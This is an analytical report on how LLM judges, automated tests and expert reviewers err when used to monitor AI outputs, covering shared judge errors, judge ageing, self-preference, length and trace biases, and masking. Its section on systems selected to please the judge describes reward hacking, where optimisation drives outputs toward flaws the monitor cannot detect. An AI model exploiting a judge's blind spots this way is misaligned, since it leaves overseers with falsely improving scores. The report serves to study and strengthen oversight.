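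They illustrated the result on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test with four options. They used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were right, to rank Claude Sonnet against hypothetical versions of it, made by correcting some of its wrong answers. In a more realistic case, they used Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to rank the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. The resulting order was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed. Today's models are much stronger, but an overseer faces the same situation whenever a new system is better than every available judge.

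### What an agreement rate leaves open

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's rate of agreement with experts, which developers often cite in its defense, is a poor measure of its bias. A judge that is right in a share r of cases can have a bias as large as 1 − r in either direction, provided there are enough good or bad outputs for all its mistakes to be of one kind.

The judge in the worked example agrees with the experts on 94.5% of outputs and has a bias of +3.5 points. Another judge with the same agreement rate could have a bias as high as +5.5 points, if all its errors were false alarms, or as low as −5.5, if they were all misses.

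If a judge agrees with the experts on 94.5% of outputs from each of two systems, it could overstate one system's rate by 5.5 points and understate the other's by the same amount. Based on agreement alone, the overseer can trust the judge's ranking only if the systems are more than 11 points apart. For an agreement rate r, the general limit is 2(1 − r). Leading models often differ by only a few points, and Dorner and colleagues conclude that ranking them would require agreement above 99% on each one. This is the worst case, and a judge with 94.5% agreement may well rank two similar systems correctly, but its agreement rate is no evidence that it will.

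High agreement with experts is especially uninformative when bad outputs are rare. If 1% of outputs are bad, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 99% of the time.

### Errors that judges share

Using several judges reduces case-dependent bias only if they make mistakes on different cases. Suppose three judges each raise false alarms on 5% of good outputs. If their errors are independent, a majority vote reduces the rate to about 0.7%. But if four of those five percentage points come from one kind of output that all three misjudge, the vote reduces the rate only to about 4%.

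*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had nine judges decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

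The judges' shared mistakes also leaned toward reporting contradictions. When all nine were wrong, about half of their errors came from reporting a contradiction where the human annotators had found none, although only 16.5% of the correct answers were contradictions. Standard ways of combining the votes, such as weighting them by each judge's accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it could have reached if the judges' errors had been independent.

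More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight judges. Together, the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety comparisons, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

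Judges from different companies made errors about as correlated as those of three Gemini models, but mixing strong and weak judges made the errors more independent. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote on the RewardBench pairs from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok did better on those pairs, at 93.3%, but the mixed panel did better on the safety comparisons, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

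*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar pattern in 130 models on two difficult benchmarks. It compared models from different developers that performed about equally well, and found that their mistakes became more similar as capability rose. If this similarity extends to a judge and the system it checks, the judge will tend to pass the system's mistakes, as in Dorner and colleagues' proof.

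Shared errors also make a comparison look more certain than it is. If ten judges who share errors vote on 100 pairs of responses, their 1,000 votes are not independent observations. In one set of simulated comparisons in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, treating the votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference 79% of the time, and counting each pair once reduced that to 52%.

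### Judges that age

A judge's error rates can also change because the systems it rates change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied judges trained specifically for judging. They sorted nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained judges on answers from one group and tested them on answers from both. Each test item was a pair of answers from the same model, one right and one wrong, and the judge had to pick the right one.

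All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Of the nine judges trained on the stronger models' answers, eight did worse on the weaker models' answers. This suggests that part of the first group's loss comes from unfamiliarity rather than from strong models' wrong answers being harder to spot.

Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On the older answers, the retrained judges ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than the judges they replaced. In some cases, new questions were a bigger problem than new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points. The judges were all fairly small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for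 a large general-purpose model that a developer has only prompted to judge.

Ageing can produce a false trend. Suppose the service's true rate stays at 10%, but its mistakes become subtler and the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The flag rate then drops from 13.5% to 12.5%, and the service appears to have improved.

Replacing the judge causes a different break in the trend. A new judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97% would be better on both measures, but it would flag 12.2% of the same stream, so the rate would appear to drop by 1.3 points on the day of the switch. An overseer can measure this drop by running both judges on the same outputs. A newer or larger judge is not always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger one was right on 68% of LLMBar's comparisons,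 against 46% for the smaller one, but it was slightly worse on the PandaLM dataset, at 77% against 78%. Successive releases of the MiniMax model brought no reliable improvement on any of the four datasets.

A trend can also mislead if the overseer measures quality only after the monitor has removed the outputs it flagged. If the service's rate of bad outputs doubled from 10% to 20%, the rate among released outputs would rise only from 1.2% to 2.6%. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking and recommends tracking a system's uncorrected performance separately. The argument is based on a mathematical model and simulations.

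### Systems selected to please the judge

In all these cases, the outputs differ for reasons unrelated to the judge. But when developers use the judge's verdicts to train a system or choose among its outputs, the outputs change in response to the judge's mistakes.

The simplest example is a service that releases only what the judge passes. About 1.2% of the released outputs are bad, down from 10%, but the judge has already missed all of these bad outputs. If the overseer ran the same judge on the released outputs, the judge would flag none of them, and the overseer would measure a rate of zero.

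Training goes further because it changes what the system produces. A bad output that passes the judge gets the same reward as a good one, and if it is easier to produce, it becomes more common. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that an optimiser favours cases where the judge's verdict differs from the truth, because the score is easiest to raise there. In Wahi's experiments, nobody had directed the optimiser to the judge's weakness. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the pass rate on Wahi's 47 contract-analysis cases was 100% with exploitation and 68.1% without it.

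*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that as optimisation continues, the judge's score usually keeps improving while real quality stops improving and eventually gets worse. The survey finds this both in training and when a system picks the best-scoring of several outputs. The table reproduces the pattern with invented numbers. It divides bad outputs into those the judge can detect and those it cannot, and keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%.

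| Stage of training | Detectable bad outputs | Undetectable bad outputs | True rate | Flag rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9% | 1% | 10% | 13.5% | 90% |
| Early | 4% | 2% | 6% | 8.7% | 67% |
| Later | 1% | 5% | 6% | 5.7% | 17% |
| Last | 0% | 12% | 12% | 4.4% | 0% |

The flag rate falls at every stage, but the service ends up worse than it started. Correcting the flag rate with the original error rates does not help. At the third stage, the corrected rate is a believable 0.8%, when the true rate is 6%. At the last stage, it is −0.7%, which is impossible and would at least alert the overseer that the error rates had changed.

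It is hard to predict how quickly a real system moves through these stages. The survey reports regular relationships between the strength of optimisation and the gap between score and quality, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cautions that studies in this field use different tasks, judges and measures. It concludes that they support a common mechanism rather than a single law.

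A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how it will perform once a system trains against it. In experiments described in the survey, judges that reasoned before scoring did consistently better on validation tasks than judges that answered directly. That advantage shrank, and often reversed, when developers used the judges for training. Retraining the judge on fresh human verdicts slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

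## Measured biases of LLM judges

Researchers can test a judge for bias by keeping the quality of the work fixed and varying something else, such as how its author describes it, or by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of human experts. Research teams used both methods in 2025 and 2026, and most of the biases they found depended on the case. Some made judges reject good work and others made them pass bad work, so an overseer cannot assume that a judge errs on the side of caution.

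### Long accounts of the work

AI agents often deliver their work with a trace, a written account of the steps they took and the checks they made. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that long, confident traces make judges too distrustful.

They wrote 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that has to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service. Each task had a correct recommendation and a faulty one that broke a single criterion. The judge saw the candidate restaurants, a set of customer reviews and the recommendation, and one of the reviews always revealed the fault. The researchers varied two things:

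- The trace had four levels: none, a short summary, a walk through each criterion, and the same walk with an extra statement that the assistant had verified one criterion again. For faulty recommendations, that statement was false.
- In half of the trials, each review had a label with the name of the restaurant it described.

Five models judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgments. The judges rejected 99.3% of the faulty recommendations without a trace and 100% with the longest one, and 98% of these rejections named the criterion that the recommendation had broken. But as the trace became more elaborate, three of the five judges also rejected many more correct recommendations:

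| Correct recommendations rejected | No trace, no labels | Longest trace, no labels | No trace, labels | Longest trace, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. Without labels, their false-alarm rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, respectively, and neither trend was statistically significant. These percentages are rough because each comes from about 57 judgments on the same 19 tasks. Across all five judges, each step up in the trace raised the odds of a false alarm by 44% (95% confidence interval 28% to 63%).

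In signal detection terms, the trace moved the judges' thresholds but barely changed how well they told good recommendations from bad ones. The bias is case-dependent because it varies with how a system presents its work. Suppose 10% of a service's outputs are bad and a judge has these five judges' average error rates without labels. It would flag 45% of outputs without a trace. If a new version of the service added a detailed trace to each output, the judge would flag 64%, and the overseer would think the service had become much worse.

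The detailed trace did reduce misses. Judges without labels missed 1.4% of faulty recommendations with no trace and none with a detailed one. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of all recommendations are faulty, this is worth the extra false alarms only when a miss costs at least about 15 times as much as a false alarm. With 10% bad outputs, as in the worked example, the ratio would have to be about 135, but the example uses a ratio of 20.

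Without labels, the judge's explanation for about 60% of the false alarms was that a review could not be matched to a restaurant. Adding labels eliminated this problem. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the judge counted a criterion as broken because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it. Qwen3's stated confidence did not help identify its mistakes. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was more useful, averaging 75.6 and 91.3 respectively.

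Because the evidence of the fault was always visible, the experiment does not show whether a confident trace can hide a less obvious fault.

### Code reviewers that find bugs in correct code

Asking a judge to explain its verdict can also make it stricter. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs, each with a description of what it should do. They drew more than 700 tasks from three benchmarks and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each. The judges could not run the code and had to give a yes-or-no verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and, if the verdict was no, a corrected program.

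The table gives the results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The first figure in each cell is the share of correct programs that the judge rejected, and the figure in brackets is the share of buggy programs that it accepted.

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% (2%) | 59% (0%) | 73% (0%) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26% (2%) | 34% (1%) | 36% (1%) |
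| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% (9%) | 23% (7%) | 34% (5%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 36% (7%) | 31% (15%) | 49% (5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% (17%) | 87% (7%) | 84% (6%) |

GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, a larger benchmark, asking it for an explanation and a fix raised its false alarms from 184 to 451 and reduced its misses from 19 to almost none. Asking for an explanation without a fix made Mistral's model more lenient, but all five judges rejected more correct programs when they had to supply a fix than when they gave only a verdict.

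Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of false alarms by the main reason given. In 48% of them, the main reason was a general claim that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would make it fail. In another 14%, it was a requirement that was not in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of these it had rejected a program that the explanation described as correct.

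The false-alarm rate also depended on the kind of program, even with the same instructions. When asked only for a verdict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 26% of correct programs on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. An overseer might measure Claude's error rates on programs like those in HumanEval and use them to correct its flag rate on programs like those in MBPP. If 10% of the new programs were buggy, Claude would flag 62% of the new programs, and the Rogan-Gladen correction would give an estimate that 50% were buggy.

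### Self-preference in hiring

A judge shows self-preference if it favours text it generated over equally good text from another source. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for this with 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, written by job seekers before LLMs were in wide use.

The researchers removed the summary from each résumé and had several models write a new one from the rest of the document, within a set length. Each model then compared two summaries of the same person, one its own and the other by the job seeker or another model, and picked the stronger. Because both summaries described the same career and appeared in random order, a consistent preference could come only from the writing.

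However, a model's summary might simply be better written. To allow for this, the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary. They also had 18 people each compare 30 pairs of summaries, without knowing who or what wrote them, to check whether a judge favoured its own summaries even among those that people considered better.

The main result is a self-preference of 67% to 82% for the major models. Self-preference here is a judge's chance of picking its own summary minus its chance of picking the job seeker's, so these models pick their own about 84% to 91% of the time.

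The results were less uniform when both summaries came from models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 69 points over those of Llama 3.3 70B but by only 28 points over those of GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference for their own summaries over other models', so their bias looks more like a general preference for LLM-written text.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in each occupation. Applicants whose summary came from the same model as the judge were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

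This bias depends on who or what wrote the text, so a constant correction cannot remove it. It causes both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, because each weaker applicant who gains a place takes it from a stronger one. An overseer comparing two systems risks the same mistake if the judge is the same model as one of them.

### Automated searches for unknown biases

These experiments each tested a bias that the researchers already suspected. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, instead automated the search for new ones. Their method starts from seven known biases and repeats four steps, for up to four rounds:

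1. A larger model, which they call the teacher, takes pairs of answers from the RewardBench benchmark and rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to exploit a known bias, for example by making it longer.
2. The judge picks the better answer in each pair and explains its choice. If it picks the wrong one, it then has to explain its reasoning further.
3. The teacher reads the explanations of the wrong choices, names biases that could account for them and merges those that overlap.
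4. For each new candidate, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a second benchmark, JudgeBench, to exploit it. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate joins the list of known biases.

The researchers applied this to seven fairly small open-weight judges and found between 14 and 48 biases in each. For example, judges preferred novel information and answers that matched the wording of a source exactly, even when another answer was as good or better. On average, the rewritten answers raised the judges' error rate on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points. The increase was largest in maths, at 11.1 points, although the judges had originally made the fewest mistakes there.

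The number of biases is less certain than the average effect, because a candidate counts as a bias if it increases the error rate at all. JudgeBench has only 620 pairs, so a change of a percentage point or two could be chance.

Lengthening a wrong answer can also mislead a judge. When the teacher rewrote wrong answers in RewardBench with the sole aim of making them longer, the error rate rose from 24.9% to 58.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 34.7% to 65.7% for Mistral 7B. Rewriting the answers to exploit the other biases also made them about 30% longer, and raised the error rates from the same baselines to 46.4% and 54.7%. Cutting these answers back to roughly their original length lowered the rates to 27.9% and 36.1%.

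Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause, because error rates stayed slightly above their original level after the answers were cut short. But most of the increase disappeared. Cutting an answer short may also remove passages that exploited some other bias, so the test cannot separate the two causes.

All these biases depend on how an answer is written. In a monitor that screens outputs, they would mainly cause misses, because they make a wrong answer look better than a right one.

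### Correctable bias and unreliable scores

An overseer can subtract a constant bias, but only if the judge's scores otherwise follow the experts'. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) tested these two properties separately. They took 1,000 requests for mental health support, each with one human reply and nine from LLMs. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, which gave 70,000 scores per judge. The analysis excluded each judge's scores for its own replies.

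The researchers measured bias as the judge's average score minus the experts'. To measure consistency, they averaged each model's scores over all conversations and calculated an intraclass correlation between the judge's averages and the experts'. A value of 1 means the two sets of averages differ only by a constant, and a value near 0 means they are barely related.

| Attribute | Bias of the four judges (points) | Consistency with experts | Experts' averages for the nine models |
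|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 3.07 to 4.51 |
| Informativeness | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 3.32 to 4.76 |
| Empathy | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84 to 0.91 | 3.62 to 4.60 |
| Relevance | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.31 to 0.73 | 4.08 to 4.89 |
| Safety | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26 to 0.69 | 4.46 to 4.96 |

For guidance, the judges scored the models too generously but ranked them in nearly the same order as the experts. Subtracting a constant would correct most of the error in the average guidance scores. The judges' safety scores were closer to the experts' on average but much less consistent with them. An overseer who looked only at bias would conclude that the judges were better at scoring safety than guidance, even though their safety scores were poor indicators of which model was safer.

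Badawi and colleagues suggest that safety may require expertise that the judges lack. The values are also low because the experts gave every model a high average for safety, so there was little difference between models for a judge to detect, and small errors could change their order. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the judges would recognise a clearly dangerous reply.

A constant bias can reverse a decision, as the empathy scores show. If a service had to average at least 4.5 for empathy, the experts would reject it because their average was about 4.0, but all four judges would approve it because they averaged more than 4.5. The consistency figures for empathy are also uncertain because they compare only nine models. For GPT-4o, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.33 to 0.89.

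A judge can be highly consistent on averages and still score individual replies inaccurately. GPT-4o's guidance scores had a mean squared error of 1.51, of which bias accounted for 0.59. If an overseer subtracted the bias, a typical score would still be almost one point away from the experts' score on a five-point scale. GPT-4o could therefore help an overseer choose between two services but would screen single replies poorly.

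### Wrong conclusions from LLM labels

Social scientists often use LLMs to label texts, for instance by political position, and then test whether the labels differ between groups. An overseer who compares the flag rates of two versions of a service does much the same. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, examined how often such tests give wrong results. They use the term "LLM hacking" for cases where a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a false conclusion, whether by accident or on purpose.

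One study repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, which produced 13 million labels. It used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The most capable models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the small models for about half. The error rate varied from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology with some models. When a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, the error rate approached 70%.

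The most common mistake was missing a real difference, which is expected of judges with fixed error rates. But false discoveries were also common, and fixed error rates cannot explain them. Pooling human and LLM labels without correcting for the LLM's errors produced a false discovery 30% to 40% of the time, compared with about 10% when using 100 human labels and no LLM labels. The higher rate suggests that the models made different mistakes on different groups' texts, as the judge did in the earlier example when it ranked version B below version A.

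An overseer could not easily have predicted which conclusions would be wrong. A model's labelling accuracy accounted for only 8% of the variation that Baumann and colleagues could explain. Wrong conclusions were also just as likely on tasks where human labellers agreed as on tasks where they disagreed.

### Automated tests that pass unacceptable code

Cheap checks other than LLM judges can have the same problems. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, uses automated tests to check whether a model's code has fixed an issue. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the test results with the judgment of the projects' maintainers.

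METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, asked four maintainers from three projects whether they would accept 296 code changes by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided the maintainers' acceptance rates for the models by 0.68.

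After this adjustment, the models' success rate was 24.2 percentage points higher when judged by the tests than by the maintainers (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the issue or broke other code, and others fell short of the project's quality standards.

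In an oversight decision, these are misses. Part of the gap arises because the tests check only what the code does, while a maintainer also cares whether others can read and maintain it. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise their code after a review, so the result does not show that the models could not write acceptable code.

The tests rarely seemed to reject valid code. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests were wrong for only one issue. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution.

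The size of the bias varied. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for the scikit-learn project and 23.3 for Sphinx. GPT-5's code had more quality problems than the Claude models' code, so a ranking based on the tests would overrate GPT-5. Models also appeared to improve 9.6 points a year faster when judged by the tests than when judged by maintainers, but METR considers this weak evidence. The difference fell to 4.1 points, well within random error, when the comparison included only models that had been the best available at their release.

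### What prompting, order-swapping and panels achieved

Xu and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by telling judges to ignore a résumé's source and consider only its content. They also tried a majority vote between the judge and smaller models that are worse at recognising their own text. These measures reduced judges' preference for their own summaries over human-written ones by 17% to 63%. After the largest reduction, a judge that had picked its own summary 91% of the time would still pick it about 65% of the time.

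In the study by Baumann and colleagues, the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, so careful wording did little to prevent them. But a researcher who wanted a particular result could have chosen among the models and a few versions of each prompt to produce a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed.

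Giving the judge better evidence helped more. The labels on the restaurant reviews cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds. When a judge rejected a program and offered a fix, Jin and Chen ran tests on both versions. They overturned the verdict if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or introduced a failure. The average false-alarm rate across the five judges fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, while misses rose by at most 2.5 points for any judge. However, this method relied partly on the benchmarks' own tests, and an overseer who had such tests could run them without a judge.

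Order-swapping is a remedy for judges that favour whichever answer comes first. The overseer shows the judge each pair in both orders and trusts the verdict only if it stays the same. This cannot catch biases unrelated to order. To build a harder version of JudgeBench, Lai and colleagues had Qwen3-32B compare 6,200 pairs whose wrong answers exploited known biases. The model chose the wrong answer in both orders for 1,341 of them. Human annotators removed 163 of these because the two answers were equivalent. That left 1,178 pairs, or 19% of the total, for which an overseer using order-swapping would have trusted a wrong verdict.

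Panels help when the judges' biases point in different directions. In the mental health data, two judges scored informativeness too high and two scored it too low, so the average bias of the four was only +0.08 points. All four scored empathy too high, with an average bias of +0.69 points.

Retraining a judge on examples of its own biases reduced its errors slightly. Lai and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset of paired answers with one marked as preferred. They rewrote the less preferred answers to exploit biases that their search had found, then trained two judges on the result. The judges' error rates on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3% and from 21.5% to 20.3%. Training on the same data without the rewriting made both judges worse.

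More capable judges sometimes had fewer of these problems. The search for unknown biases found 48 in the Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters, 27 in the one with 7 billion and 19 in the one with 14 billion. On the harder version of JudgeBench, which contains only pairs that another judge had got wrong twice, GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of pairs and Doubao-Seed-1.6 on 20.4%.

A strongly biased judge can still be useful. Suppose, as in the worked example, that 10% of programs are buggy, a miss costs $100 and a false alarm costs $5. With the error rates from HumanEval, following GPT-4o's plain yes-or-no verdicts would cost about $1.42 per program, excluding the price of the check. That is slightly more than the $1.25 for the judge in the worked example. If GPT-4o also had to explain and fix, its false alarms would raise the cost to about $3.29, which is still less than the $4.50 it would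 cost to block every program unchecked.

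## How far expert review is from unbiased

Most of the studies of LLM judges above treated human verdicts as the truth, and the worked example assumes the expert is never wrong. Real experts disagree with one another and sometimes all make the same mistake. Adding reviewers can average out their disagreements but cannot remove a mistake they share.

### The break-even budget with a biased expert

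Suppose the experts' verdicts put the rate of bad outputs e points too high or too low on average. The mean squared error of their estimate is then e² + σ²C/B, which never falls below e² however much the overseer spends. Setting it equal to the judge's error gives a new break-even budget:

B* = (σ²C − s²c)/(b² − e²)

This is roughly σ²C/(b² − e²), because the judge's random error is very small. The table keeps σ² at 0.09 and the judge's bias at 3.5 points.

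| Expert bias (points) | Break-even budget | Expert reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,467 | 73 |
| 1 | $1,598 | 80 |
| 2 | $2,179 | 109 |
| 3 | $5,531 | 277 |
| 3.4 | $26,053 | 1,303 |
| 3.5 or more | None: the judge is better at any budget | |

A one-point bias in expert review hardly matters. With a two-point bias, the judge becomes the better choice on the overseer's $2,000 budget, because the hundred reviews it buys have a mean squared error of 13.0 squared points, compared with 12.3 for the judge.

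The direction of the bias changes these figures somewhat, because the variance of a verdict depends on how often experts flag an output. The break-even budget is about $2,560 if they flag 12% of outputs instead of 10%, and about $1,780 if they flag 8%.

The direction of the experts' bias matters much more when the overseer uses them to measure the judge. If the experts flag 12%, the judge's 13.5% would look only 1.5 points too high. The original formula would then give a break-even budget of about $7,990, so the overseer would rely on the judge at budgets where expert review is better. If the experts flag 8%, the judge would look 5.5 points too high, and the formula would give $594. Correcting the judge with these experts' verdicts would also reproduce the experts' rate instead of the true one.

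### How random mistakes turn into bias

When experts score work on a scale, one expert's high score can offset another's low one, but errors in yes-or-no verdicts on something rare do not cancel out in the same way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and each expert carelessly misjudges 2.5% of the good outputs and 2.5% of the bad ones. On average, an expert misses 2.5 bad outputs and wrongly flags 22.5 good ones. The expert therefore flags 120 outputs, or 12% instead of the true 10%, which is a bias of 2 percentage points.

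Having several experts review the same output reduces this bias, but reviewing more outputs doesn't. If three experts vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 0.18% of outputs, and the bias falls to 0.15 points. But the price per output rises to $60, so $2,000 pays for 33 outputs instead of 100. Single reviews have a lower mean squared error for budgets up to about $8,400, and three reviews per output have a lower one above that.

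If all three experts misjudge the same 2.5% of outputs, the vote costs three times as much and the bias stays at 2 points.

### How often experts disagree

In HealthBench, OpenAI's dataset of health conversations, physicians judged whether a model's response met a criterion, such as asking for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, most of which had only two reviewers.

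If two reviewers disagree that often because of independent careless mistakes, each is wrong about 13% of the time. Reviewers with that error rate would flag about 20% of the outputs in the worked example, twice the true rate, and the judge would be more accurate at every budget. These estimates are rough because reviewers may make fewer mistakes when most outputs are clearly good, and some HealthBench cases may have no settled answer.

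Removing unusually strict or lenient reviewers would barely reduce disagreement in HealthBench. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while 81.8% was specific to the case. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual records, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

Better information might help somewhat more. The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times higher when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and neither the wording of a case nor its medical specialty helped much to predict where physicians would differ.

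People are also inconsistent when they compare two answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether a preference stays the same when the two answers swap places. On the harder tasks, human evaluators were inconsistent on about 33% of pairs, and the best LLM judges on nearly a quarter. Those judges were therefore more consistent than people, though not necessarily less biased.

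### Agreement between experts as a standard for judges

Because experts disagree, researchers often compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. OpenAI did this for GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations. In the public part of the set, experts in each occupation compared deliverables, such as reports and spreadsheets, without labels showing who or what had made them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

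*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) reports that two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and that an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. (Cases where only one of the two called a tie counted as half an agreement.) The grader therefore seems only about five percentage points worse than an expert.

However, both figures include the experts' mistakes. If we ignore ties and assume all mistakes are independent, 70.8% agreement means each expert picks the better deliverable about 82% of the time, so even a perfect grader would agree with an expert only about 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with such an expert 65.7% of the time is right about 74% of the time, so the accuracy gap is about eight points, not five.

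The grader also agreed less with experts on deliverables from OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues relate to self-preference. They do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

Results in medicine are similar. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement in HealthBench ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between a physician and a model. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, found that physicians agreed slightly more with each other than with LLM graders on a sample of the English data. On an agreement score that weights met and unmet criteria equally and equals 1 for complete agreement, physicians scored 0.728 with each other, and LLM graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 with the physicians.

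*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, treats agreement between people as a realistic reference point for an automated judge. It compared two separate groups of physicians, one mostly junior and one mostly senior, on 82,500 decisions each. This comparison can show whether senior physicians apply a different standard, but it cannot reveal a mistake that both groups make.

High agreement can come from a shared mistake. If every expert in the worked example wrongly flagged the same good outputs, they would agree completely and still overstate the rate. A judge that was right about those outputs would seem less accurate than the experts. Badawi and colleagues allow for this in their mental health study by treating the experts' ratings as a baseline for comparison rather than as the truth.

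### Mistakes in expert-made answer keys

Shared mistakes are easier to find where a proof or calculation can settle the answer. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original math problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it, and other experts reviewed each problem. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath*, their announcement of the benchmark, that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20.

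In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the FrontierMath benchmark, reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month it released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

The early and late figures aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmark grew in between and the two reviews may have counted different faults. But the difference is so large that the second reviewers probably missed most of the errors. Someone who checks a problem by following its author's solution can easily accept its mistakes.

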